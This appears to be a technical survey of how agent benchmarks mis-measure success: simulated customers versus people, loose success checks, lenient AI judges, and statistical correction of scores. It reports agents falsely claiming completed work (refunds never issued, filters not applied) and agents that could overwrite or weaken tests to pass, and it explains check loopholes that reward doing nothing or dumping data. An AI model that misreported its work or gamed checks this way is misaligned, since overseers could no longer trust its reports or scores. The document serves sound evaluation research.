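The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Stronger models weren't reliably better simulators. Scores rose within the GPT family, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the smaller, older Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

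A developer who wants an accurate success rate shouldn't choose a simulator by this index, because only one sixth of it depends on the agent's success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of all 31 simulators but an index of 60.3, the second lowest among the general-purpose models. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest indices and a calibration error of 17.2 points.

The behavioural part of the index may also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a 2026 paper by a different team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues), planted ten faults in simulated users working with agents on web apps, games and other products. One fault made the user approve broken work, and another made it state its requirements at the start. A version of the behavioural part detected none of the ten, while three other sets of measures detected five or six each. The team's own measures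 detected all ten, although the team had also designed the faults. The index was built for customer service and might do better there, but revealing requirements too early is one of the faults it was meant to detect.

### Different simulators, different customers

*Lost in Simulation*, the other large comparison of simulated users with people, first measured how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's score. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages only three runs, but a difference of up to 9 points could easily reverse the ranking of two similar agents if their developers used different simulators.

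The effect may be smaller when the simulated user has less to do. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents ask users for help while working with apps, reports a standard deviation of 2.2 points across simulators, but the main score still rose from 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user to 44.5 with GPT-5. Reviewers found only 4 wrong replies among 312, but they were judging whether a person might plausibly say the same thing, so the agent's success rate with real people could still differ.

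*Lost in Simulation* had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempt 4 of 18 retail tasks. It used three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from zero to five successes in five simulated runs, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the calibration error was 15.1 points.

The results varied with who the customers were. The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The inflation column below subtracts each group's success rate from the simulated 50%:

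| Participants | Real success rate | Inflation (points) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | +10.6 | 20.3 |
| US, AAVE, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | +16.6 | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | +3.8 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | +6.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | +6.3 | 17.6 |

The same simulated score was almost exactly right overall for one group of Americans and more than 10 points too high for another. The dialect difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The difference grew with age, although only 22 AAVE speakers were 55 or older. The agent also took the right action with the wrong details more often for AAVE speakers. Because the researchers recruited participants by race and dialect together, they can't separate the effects of the two. The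 differences between countries were not statistically significant.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers, which suggests that the simulator follows its brief more closely than people do. But the people were role-playing, and they can misread a brief about someone else's shopping, while real customers know what they bought. Some of the failures with people may therefore have been caused by the role-play, and if so, the agent's success rate with real customers would be higher than the study found.

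### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that the agent usually did better with a simulated customer than with people, and that simulated customers were much more polite. Inflation was up to 14.2 points in the first study, the highest from many simulators, and 4.8 points in the second. The fairest comparison is for GPT-4o, which played the customer in both. Its inflation was at most 9.6 points in the first study, which is consistent with the 4.8 points in the second. The second study's evidence is weaker because its success rate with simulated customers comes from 90 runs and has a standard error of about 4 points.

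*Lost in Simulation* may have reduced the gap by instructing customers to give the agent their email address first. Participants therefore skipped the kind of identity problem that delayed the air purifier return. People and simulated customers in that study also took similar numbers of turns and used similar numbers of words per turn. If simulators gain mainly by giving identifying details clearly, the instruction would have removed much of their advantage, but neither study tested that.

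The apparent disagreement is about difficult tasks. The hardest tasks in *Lost in Simulation* had no simulated successes, so the simulations could only underestimate success on them. These tasks account for about 5 of the 15.1 points of calibration error. Tasks with five simulated successes out of five can likewise only produce overestimates, which weakens the finding that simulators overestimate success on the easiest tasks in every country.

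The overestimate on moderately hard tasks is more convincing. Three tasks had a simulated success rate of 60%, but the agent succeeded on them only 39.0% of the time with US participants. Selection doesn't explain this drop, because the average across all the retail tasks was about 68%, so tasks selected for scoring 60% should score about the same or slightly higher on new runs. However, this evidence comes from only three tasks.

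Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this problem by averaging over 31 simulators to set each task's difficulty. But they report only one calibration error per simulator, not the direction of the error in each difficulty group. Their results therefore support the claim that simulators usually make tasks easier overall, but can't be used to check the pattern across difficulty levels.

### Making simulated customers more human

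Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini, as the simulated user, behave more like a person on 50 tasks. They prompted it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, and the share of its words that came in the first two turns fell from 43% to 38%, against 32% for people. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, twice as often as people. Its calibration error also rose from 18 to 29 points, so it became a worse guide to the agent's real success rate.

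*Lost in Simulation* also tested a smaller change, telling GPT-4o to use polite expressions sparingly. Simulated success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level. The paper interprets this as sensitivity to the prompt. However, even with an unchanged prompt, seven or eight of the tasks would be expected to move by chance if their true success rates equaled the original estimates. For example, a task with a true success rate of 60% gets exactly three successes in five runs only about 35% of the time.

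*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared more elaborate methods of simulating customers on 483 of the human conversations from the 451-person study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. When three language models played the customer without a persona, the measured success rates were off by 9, 21 and 21 points. Personas often made the error larger. With Llama 3.1 8B, three existing persona-based methods were off by 43, 45 and 54 points. All three must have underestimated the agent's success rate, because even a score of 100% would be only 39 points too high.

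Their own method, CUE, turns recorded conversations into persona instructions and example messages. It reduced the error from 21 to 12 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made almost no difference with GPT 5.4 Mini, and increased the error from 21 to at least 32 points with Llama. A developer would have to recheck the method for each language model.

A lower score isn't proof of a more realistic simulator, because a simulated customer who forgets why they called can make a good agent fail. Li and colleagues found that user models trained on real conversations substantially lowered the measured performance of AI assistants, exposing weaknesses that more cooperative simulators had hidden. That may be true in ordinary chat, but in customer service, Kantharuban and Mueller found that one such model, UserLM, missed the human success rate by 39 points.

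### What a broken instruction proves

ARGUS, the simulator that tracks the customer's open requests in a stack, is designed to make simulated customers follow their instructions. Zheng and colleagues had an AI judge check each conversation for 12 kinds of violation, such as inventing an order number, revealing information too early, forgetting a request or ending the conversation without the required stop signal. The judge found at least one violation in 33.6% of recorded successes with ARGUS, compared with 48.1% to 60.6% with the five other simulation methods.

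These "false positives" aren't measured failures with real customers. The violations range from serious leaks to minor departures from the script. In one hotel booking, the customer was supposed to ask for an expensive hotel and then, if there were several, choose the cheapest. The agent offered two expensive hotels, at £147 and £237, and the simulated customer immediately picked the cheaper one. The judge counted this as a violation because the customer had skipped asking for an expensive hotel. The booking was correct, and a real person with the same preferences would very likely have made the same choice.

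With Qwen models as the customer, average success on the retail tasks rose from 48.8% with the standard simulator to 58.6% with ARGUS, even though removing violations should lower the score if most of the flawed successes were really failures. On the airline tasks, average success hardly changed, from 41.3% to 40.4%. One likely reason for the retail increase is that some violations hurt the agent, which can't complete a request the simulated customer leaves out. The standard simulator left out part of the customer's goal in 18.5% of retail conversations, compared with 10.6% for ARGUS.

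The reduction is probably real, though its exact size depends on the judge. The most common violation was breaking a constraint, such as a rule about when to reveal something. ARGUS roughly halved it, from 44.8% to 21.7% of retail conversations. It also cut missing stop signals from 11.8% to 1.8%, but these have little to do with whether a customer is realistic. The judge agreed well with human labels overall, but less well on broken constraints and if-then instructions. The human labellers often disagreed with each other about the if-then instructions too.

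Some evidence suggests that leaks help agents. When Zheng and colleagues trained simulators on conversations selected only for task success, the training data included customers who gave information away too early. Selecting individual turns for good behaviour instead lowered the agent's success rate in four of six comparisons, but only by 1.4 to 3.2 points, and the rate rose slightly in the other two.

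Zheng and colleagues also suggest scoring agents only on conversations without violations. This would remove successes that depended on a leak, but it could introduce another bias. Long tasks with many conditions give the simulator more chances to break a rule, so the remaining conversations would probably contain too many easy tasks. An agent could then score higher on the filtered benchmark than on the original, even if every remaining success was genuine.

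## Success checks that pass failed runs

A success check can pass a run in which the agent failed the task, even when the environment and the customer behave realistically. Sometimes the final state is correct only because nothing happened. Sometimes the check accepts an answer that merely resembles the right one, or an AI judge accepts the agent's own account of its work.

### A correct database after no work

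In one τ-bench airline task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, and for some tasks it also looks for required text in the agent's messages. For this task, the expected database is the same as the starting one and no text is required, so an agent that never replies passes.

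*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. The airline score is higher because far more airline tasks involve a customer requesting something the agent should refuse. The do-nothing agent helps no customers, so its entire airline score is inflation. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored only 35% on the airline tasks.

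The database check is strict when a task requires a change to the database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that altering one database write in a passing run lowered its score from 1 to 0. It also reports that an empty run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks, slightly fewer than Zhu and colleagues found.

An agent that does nothing passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). On those tasks, the check can't distinguish an agent that correctly refused from one that gave up, or from one that promised a refund and never issued it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on the 50 tasks, and at least seven scored between 10% and 30%, below the idle agent's score. Agents that act can fail tasks that an idle agent passes, so subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't fix the problem. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks (54%), but as few as 8 of those may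 have required any change to the database.

### What later versions fixed

Many later corrections to τ-bench address wrong answer keys and unclear instructions. *SABER* (2025) introduced τ-bench Verified, which clarifies requests such as "pay with the credit card" from a customer who has several. A separate version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, adopted many outside corrections and also mentions tighter evaluation criteria in its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement.

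The official airline check still seems to have the do-nothing loophole. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the scoring rules in version 1.0.0, from March 2026. In retail, a language model now also checks written statements about what the agent should have done, but only 40 of the 114 tasks have such statements. The airline check still uses only the database and required text. An agent can therefore pass an airline task without refusing anything if the database should stay unchanged and the task requires no text.

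The requirement missing from a success check is sometimes already written in the task. A sample task in EvalScope's *tau2 bench* documentation has no expected actions and no required text, only a statement that the agent should refuse the cancellation. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation, uses a grading model to check such goals on airline tasks, which should keep failed runs from passing if the grading model is accurate. The newer telecom tasks avoid the problem by design. According to Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, completing one always leaves a measurable change in the environment.

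Another scoring rule inflates scores by removing failures. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) explains that τ-bench treats an empty reply or a malformed tool call as an infrastructure error. It retries the run up to three times and excludes it from the score if the error persists. Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on airline tasks under this rule, but 28.7% when the researchers counted such runs as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.3% and 87.3% respectively, so the rule made little difference to a strong agent.

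### Answers matched too loosely

Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs all the data in the database. It scored 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks, slightly more than the do-nothing agent. The extra successes came from tasks where the check looks for a piece of text anywhere in the agent's reply, so a reply containing all the data passes.

AI judges can also be too lenient when comparing answers. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Logan Airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. One agent answered 53 minutes, with 45 for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the judge accepted it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that loose matching and judge errors raise WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

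The effect was much larger in CVE-Bench, where agents attack vulnerable web applications. In one type of attack, the agent has to make the database run a SLEEP command, which delays its response. The check only searched the database log for the word "SLEEP", so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This inflated scores by 32.5 points.

### Trivial agents as a floor test

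Developers can look for such faults by running agents that cannot do the tasks. In their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask developers to report the results. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, had a published result of this kind.

The best trivial agent to use depends on the check. A do-nothing agent exposes tasks that count an unchanged environment as success, and an agent that outputs everything exposes loose text matching. Random choices are more useful when each step has only a few options. *CogArena* (2026), which runs agents through behavioural experiments, used a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. Random responses passed four of the original checks too easily, so the developers tightened two, replaced one and dropped one. In the next 100 sessions, the script's pass rate was below 50% on every check.

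*CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, recommends removing any family of tasks that a trivial agent solves. In τ-bench, this would remove the refusal tasks, which test whether an agent follows the airline's rules when a customer asks for something they don't allow, such as a refund. It would be better to keep those tasks and require the agent to tell the customer that it can't grant the request.

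A success check can be unsound even if an agent that does nothing scores zero. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent can overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Testing with a do-nothing agent wouldn't reveal this flaw, so *TensorBench* (2026), another programming benchmark, also audits the agents' actual runs. Its auditors looked for empty code changes, weakened tests and new tests that pass whatever the code does. They concluded that two agents' pass rates, 22.1% and 31.7%, were especially likely to overstate how many tasks the agents had completed.

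### Judges that believe the agent

WorkArena++ tests agents on workplace software. In one task, the agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. It tried several times without success, then wrote in its reasoning that it had applied the filter. The AI judge repeated this claim and passed the run.

This case comes from Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of 12 AI judges and of the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. These are the success rates on WebArena:

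| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's success, and the rules understated it. One rule accepted only the name "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence that correctly named the park. Both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o 9 points ahead. All three columns cover the same runs, so differences between runs can't explain the reversal.

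The error counts here are calculated from the published percentages. The agents actually succeeded in 119 of 310 runs. The judge passed 45 of the 191 failures (an f of 24%) and rejected 13 of the successes (an m of 11%). The rules passed only 17 failures (9%) but rejected 55 successes (46%). Because f + m is lower for the judge, it should on average preserve about 66% of the real gaps between agents, compared with 45% for the rules. The judge still reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL because its error rates differed between agents, so it overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 8.

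Across all five benchmarks, at least 30% of the successes recorded by each AI judge were false, compared with 16% of those recorded by the rules. A later audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), examined 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. It could find more successes that the rules had missed, but it could not find false successes because it excluded all runs scored as successes.

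The drop in the false success share from 30% to 20% with newer judges is weak evidence that they make fewer errors. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested judges including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on airline and retail conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The judges were given the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls. Of the conversations the main judge accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. These agents succeeded more often than the web agents did, which lowers the false success share even if the judge is no better. With GPT-4o's error rates from WebArena, the share would have been lower still, at about 15%, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

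The newer judges ranked agents well when the agents' success rates differed widely. Across 25 combinations of model and temperature setting, the main judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the benchmark's. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time.

### When the agent says the task is done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim success in runs they failed. The τ²-bench data covers 9,876 runs by eight models, including 1,730 failures. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, for example by announcing a refund that the database didn't contain. In AppWorld, where agents work with personal apps, they claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they explicitly reported success or failure.

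The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer has its own tools and can check whether the phone works. That ability may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Telecom also differs from the other tasks in other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

τ²-bench scored all these runs as failures, so they weren't false positives in its results. They would become false positives if a judge that trusts the agent's closing message replaced the database check. Advani tested five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on telling false claims from real successes. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the judge is more suspicious of a randomly chosen false claim than of a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident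 phrases about completed work made the judges more likely to accept a run, whether or not it had succeeded.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. Advani suggests using such classifiers to choose runs for human review. But they need labelled failures from the same kind of work, and an agent trained against one could learn to avoid the words that get runs flagged.

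The judges' AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld is less informative than it looks. The test asked judges whether the task was complete, then measured how well their answers separated false claims of success from failures the agent admitted. The task was incomplete in both cases, so even a perfect judge could score about 0.5.

The τ²-bench figures may also undercount false claims, because Advani treats every run that passes the benchmark's check as a true success. If an agent falsely tells a customer that it has issued a forbidden refund, the database stays correct and the run can pass.

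### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Some developers check whether the customer would be satisfied instead of whether the task succeeded. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate customer satisfaction in 150 τ²-bench conversations without knowing the outcomes. The task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations rated at least 5 out of 7, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a high rating was almost no evidence of success or failure.

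In one case, the researchers cut the agent off in the middle of a task. The conversation failed, but human raters gave it 4.6 out of 7, the highest rating of any deliberately weakened version.

An AI rater that saw only the conversation did little better than the human panel. Of the conversations it rated satisfactory, 32.7% had failed, compared with 40.2% overall. That share was higher for airline tasks (62.1%) than for retail tasks (24.1%). One likely reason is that airline agents more often have to refuse a request, and a customer may be happier with an agent that breaks the rules.

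These failure rates depend on τ²-bench's own check, which also has faults. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were impossible to solve or had answers that depended on chance. Some conversations marked as failed may therefore have been reasonable service. This could change the exact percentages, but satisfaction would still be a poor substitute for checking what the agent did.

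### When a learned judge scores a learned simulator

With a learned simulator and a learned judge, a real failure can become a recorded success in two ways. The simulator may invent a success that the judge accepts, or it may show the failure correctly and the judge may miss it. Let s be the share of real failures that the simulator shows as successes. Let f_J be the share of simulated failures that the judge accepts, and m_J the share of simulated successes that it rejects. The false positive rate of the whole benchmark is then:

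f = s(1 − m_J) + (1 − s)f_J

Suppose s is 20%, f_J is 10% and m_J is 5%. Out of 100 real failures, the simulator shows 20 as successes, and the judge accepts 19 of them. It shows the other 80 as failures, and the judge wrongly accepts 8. The benchmark therefore records 27 false positives. If the simulator had shown every failure correctly, there would have been only 10.

The two also combine to cause misses. If the simulator shows 10% of real successes as failures, then out of 100 real successes the judge accepts 85.5 of the 90 shown correctly and 1 of the 10 shown as failures. The miss rate m is 13.5%. An agent with a real success rate of 30% would score about 45%:

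0.30 × 86.5% + 0.70 × 27% = 44.9%

The simulator alone would shrink the gaps between agents to 70% of their real size, and the judge alone to 85%. Together they shrink the gaps to 59.5%, the product of the two. Caban proposes multiplying the validity of each stage to get a rough upper bound on the validity of the whole evaluation. For gaps in success rates, the product is exact if the judge's errors depend only on whether the simulation shows a success or a failure.

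Whether a judge catches a false success may depend on how the simulator produced it. A video model that invents a successful grasp may also make the cup flicker, which could lead the judge to reject the run. A text simulator can instead make the error harder to catch. If it wrongly states that a box is on the table, the agent will report the same thing, and a judge reading the transcript will find no contradiction.

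Developers can check a judge by asking people to label some of the simulated runs. In the example, accurate labellers would find that 41% of the runs show a success (27 points from real successes and 14 from real failures). The judge's score is 45%, so the developer would conclude that it is 4 points too high, when it is 15 points above the real rate of 30%. A perfect judge would still give a score of 41%, which is 11 points too high.

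Measuring s requires paired trials. More labellers wouldn't reveal the missing 11 points, because those successes do appear in the simulated runs. As Caban points out, raters can agree perfectly about a distorted simulation.

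## Correcting a score with known error rates

A developer who knows a benchmark's false positive rate f and miss rate m can estimate the real success rate from the simulated one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for disease screening. A screening test misses some ill people and flags some healthy ones, so the share who test positive differs from the share who are ill. In a benchmark, a real success corresponds to having the illness, and a simulated success to testing positive.

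### From 36% back to 10%

Grouping the terms of the equation for the simulated success rate gives:

p = f + (1 − f − m)θ

Subtracting f and dividing by 1 − f − m gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p − f) / (1 − f − m)

The invented simulator with an f of 30% and an m of 10% gave a score of 36% to an agent whose real success rate was 10%. The correction recovers the real rate:

θ = (0.36 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10

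An agent that always fails would score 30% in this simulator, and one that always succeeds would score 90%. A score of 36% is a tenth of the way from 30% to 90%, so the corrected rate is 10%.

To estimate f and m, the developer needs a calibration set of cases with known true outcomes. The developer gets these by having people label some of the runs for an AI judge, or by running paired trials for a whole simulator, and then counts the false positives and misses to calculate both rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (f = 3.2%) and missed 9 of 70 similar ones (m = 12.9%). The corrected share of similar pairs was therefore (p − 0.032)/0.840.

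The calibration set doesn't need the same success rate as the benchmark, because f depends only on the failures and m only on the successes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with its own method, which calibrates the judge's scores directly against true outcomes. That method was off by 14 points when the success rate in the calibration set was 30% or 70%, while the average error of the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed below 0.7 points. So in principle, a developer could calibrate a simulator with one agent and correct the scores of another.

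### How uncertain the result is

The corrected rate has two sources of sampling error: the limited number of benchmark tasks and the limited size of the calibration set. Lee and colleagues include both in the variance:

Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/n_F + θ² m(1 − m)/n_S] / (1 − f − m)²

Here n is the number of simulated tasks, and n_F and n_S are the numbers of real failures and real successes in the calibration set. A simple 95% interval is θ ± 1.96√Var(θ). Lee and colleagues refine it for small samples by adding about two successes and two failures to the benchmark results, and one correct and one incorrect case to the counts used to estimate each error rate. They also shift the centre slightly and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%.

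Suppose the score of 36% comes from 1,000 simulated tasks, and the error rates come from 100 real failures and 100 real successes. The simple interval is 10% ± 14 points, and the refined one runs from 0% to 23%. Uncertainty about f accounts for 88% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of simulated tasks would reduce the margin only from 14.4 to 13.5 points. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with these error rates and sample sizes, the refined interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

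Changing the mix of calibration cases to about three failures for every success, following Lee and colleagues' rule, would cut the margin slightly, to about 12 points. A developer can collect more failures by using harder tasks or a weaker agent, but this only works if f is the same on those tasks or with that agent.

For a single agent, the correction is often a poor use of real trials. Running the agent on 200 real tasks would measure its 10% success rate to within about 4 points, without a simulator. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than direct testing with the same number of true labels. If f and m are equal and simulated tasks are unlimited, both must be below about 15%. Just under that limit, the correction does better only for success rates near 50%, but with error rates of 10% it does better for success rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven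 AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. With less accurate judges or simulators, the correction saves real trials only when one calibration set can be used for several agents.

The uncertainty grows quickly as 1 − f − m approaches zero, because every sampling error is divided by that number. The table shows the simple margins for an agent with a real success rate of 50%, with the same sample sizes as before:

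| f | m | 1 − f − m | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.8 | ±6 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.6 | ±10 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.3 | ±23 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.1 | ±72 |

At zero, the formula has no answer, because every agent has the same expected score.

### Results below 0% and above 100%

The corrected rate is negative when the score is below f, and above 100% when the score is above 1 − m. This can happen by chance, or because the error rates are wrong for the agent.

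In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) measured how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. An AI judge checked each title, so a "positive" here is a missing item. For films, the four models had raw rates of 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, and the correction made the first three negative. The published figures imply that the judge wrongly marked 1 of 40 catalogued films as missing, which gives an estimated f of 2.5%, higher than those three raw rates. Ravikumar instead attributes the negative results to having only three hand-labelled titles that were really missing, but those labels affect only the denominator. With one error in 40, the true f could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%, so the calibration set was too small to correct such low rates.

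When a corrected score falls below 0% or above 100%, many researchers replace it with 0% or 100%. This gives a usable number but can hide a bad calibration. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorised limits, does this with its corrected rates but treats them only as a sensitivity analysis. Its main results are the uncorrected estimate and a lower bound from violations that a program can verify.

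Researchers often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, or repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data. In some resamples, the correction's denominator may be zero or less. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a study of safety models in drug discovery, advises against discarding those resamples, because they show that the data can't reliably support the correction.

### From AI judges to whole simulators

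Recent work on language models mostly applies the correction to AI judges and other automatic labellers. *AuAu* (2026) calls it "adjusted count" and uses it to measure authoritarian leanings in language models' answers. *SALUS* (2026) uses it to estimate how many tasks in database-query benchmarks contain annotation errors. With 200 hand-labelled tasks, it estimates that 27% of the tasks in the Spider benchmark contain such errors, with a 95% interval of 21% to 33%.

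Applying the correction to a whole simulator extends this work. The formula stays the same, but the calibration set has to be built by comparing simulated runs with real ones. In the previous section's example, a simulator and a judge together scored an agent at 45% when its real success rate was 30%. Correcting for the judge's errors alone gives 41%, the share of runs in which the simulation shows a success. Correcting for the combined error rates (27% and 13.5%) gives 30%.

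The robot experiments by Liu and colleagues show that correcting only for the judge's errors can remove little of the error in a score. An agent that never succeeded from unfamiliar bowl positions scored 36% in their uncorrected video model. With their classifier's error rates on real benchmark videos (an f of 10.7% and an m of 2.9%), the corrected score would still be 29%.

No published study appears to have tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on a whole simulator. The data needed for such a test are also scarce in some areas. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that most results for robot agents that write code come from simulation alone, with no paired real trials.

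The closest test is *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which checked simulated smart-home runs against real devices, using a camera to see whether a light had changed. The simulator passed all 240 light trials, but the camera showed 42 brief failures, such as a lamp that was still on when the software checked it. *SimVerity* then estimated how often simulated passes fail in reality for different kinds of action and timing, and used these estimates to predict failures in a setup it hadn't measured, where a door or window sensor triggers a lamp. The predictions beat a simpler baseline in all eleven test sessions.

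This is evidence that a simulator's errors can be predictable in a new setting. But Zhan and colleagues predicted the false success share, which depends on how often the agent really fails. They also mostly used fixed sequences of actions, so the test doesn't show whether error rates carry over from a weak agent to a strong one. The Rogan–Gladen correction couldn't have been used on the 240 light trials because the simulator passed every trial, so f was 100%, m was 0% and the denominator was zero.

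### Do error rates carry over between agents?

The TextWorld results from Huang and colleagues allow a small test of the correction. They didn't try it, so the corrected figures here are calculated from their published counts. Qwen3-1.7B had 69 false positives in 193 real failures and 1 miss in 7 real successes, so f is 35.8%, m is 14.3% and the denominator is 0.50. The fourth column of the table applies these rates to every agent. The last column uses rates pooled from the other four agents.

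| Agent | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Corrected with Qwen3-1.7B's rates | Corrected with the other agents' pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 42.5% | 13.5% | −4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.5% | 37.5% | 3.5% (by construction) | −26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 100% | 129% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 100% | 129% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 129% | 100% |

The correction works tolerably for Qwen3-0.6B, the agent most similar to Qwen3-1.7B. It reduces the overestimate from 42.5 points to 13.5, and the corrected score's margin of about 19 points includes the true value of zero.

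For the stronger agents, the formula gives an impossible 129%. m was estimated from only seven tasks, and the excess comes from a single miss among them. Without that miss, the corrected rate would be 100%. Still, no calibration set could have recovered Qwen3-8B's real rate of 87%, because when the score is 100%, the formula gives (1 − f)/(1 − f − m), which is never below 100% as long as the denominator is positive. With Qwen3-8B's own rates, an f of 100% and an m of 0%, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

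Pooling the other agents works better, reducing the average error from 18.5 points to about 4 if negative rates count as zero. However, the corrected scores then fall into only two groups, at 0% and 100%. A developer could see which agents nearly always fail, but couldn't tell Qwen3-8B from GPT-5.

Huang and colleagues' retrained simulator provides a second test. For Qwen3-1.7B, f was 34/193 and m was 2/7. Correcting with these rates changes Qwen3-0.6B's score from 9.5% to −15%, and Qwen3-8B's from 97% to 148%. The estimate of m is again based on only seven tasks, but here even the two weak agents seem to have different false positive rates, 9.5% and 17.6%.

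AI judges have the same problem. In the WebArena runs that experts labelled for Lù and colleagues, the GPT-4o judge had an overall f of 24% and an m of 11%. Correcting each agent's score with these rates reduces the average error only from 10 points to 9. Three of the four scores become more accurate, but Llama 3.3's falls from 27.6% to 6%, far below the experts' figure of 22.4%. This test favours the correction, because the error rates come from the same runs.

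### Sharing one calibration set

Shared error rates are especially risky for comparing two agents. If both corrections use the same f and m, the corrected gap is:

θ(A) − θ(B) = (p(A) − p(B)) / (1 − f − m)

As long as the denominator is positive, the correction never changes which agent is ahead. If differences in error rates between agents have reversed a ranking, the correction keeps the wrong order and makes the gap look larger.

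*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and an AI judge marked the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better. The judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction with a shared calibration set put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's 1 − f − m was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

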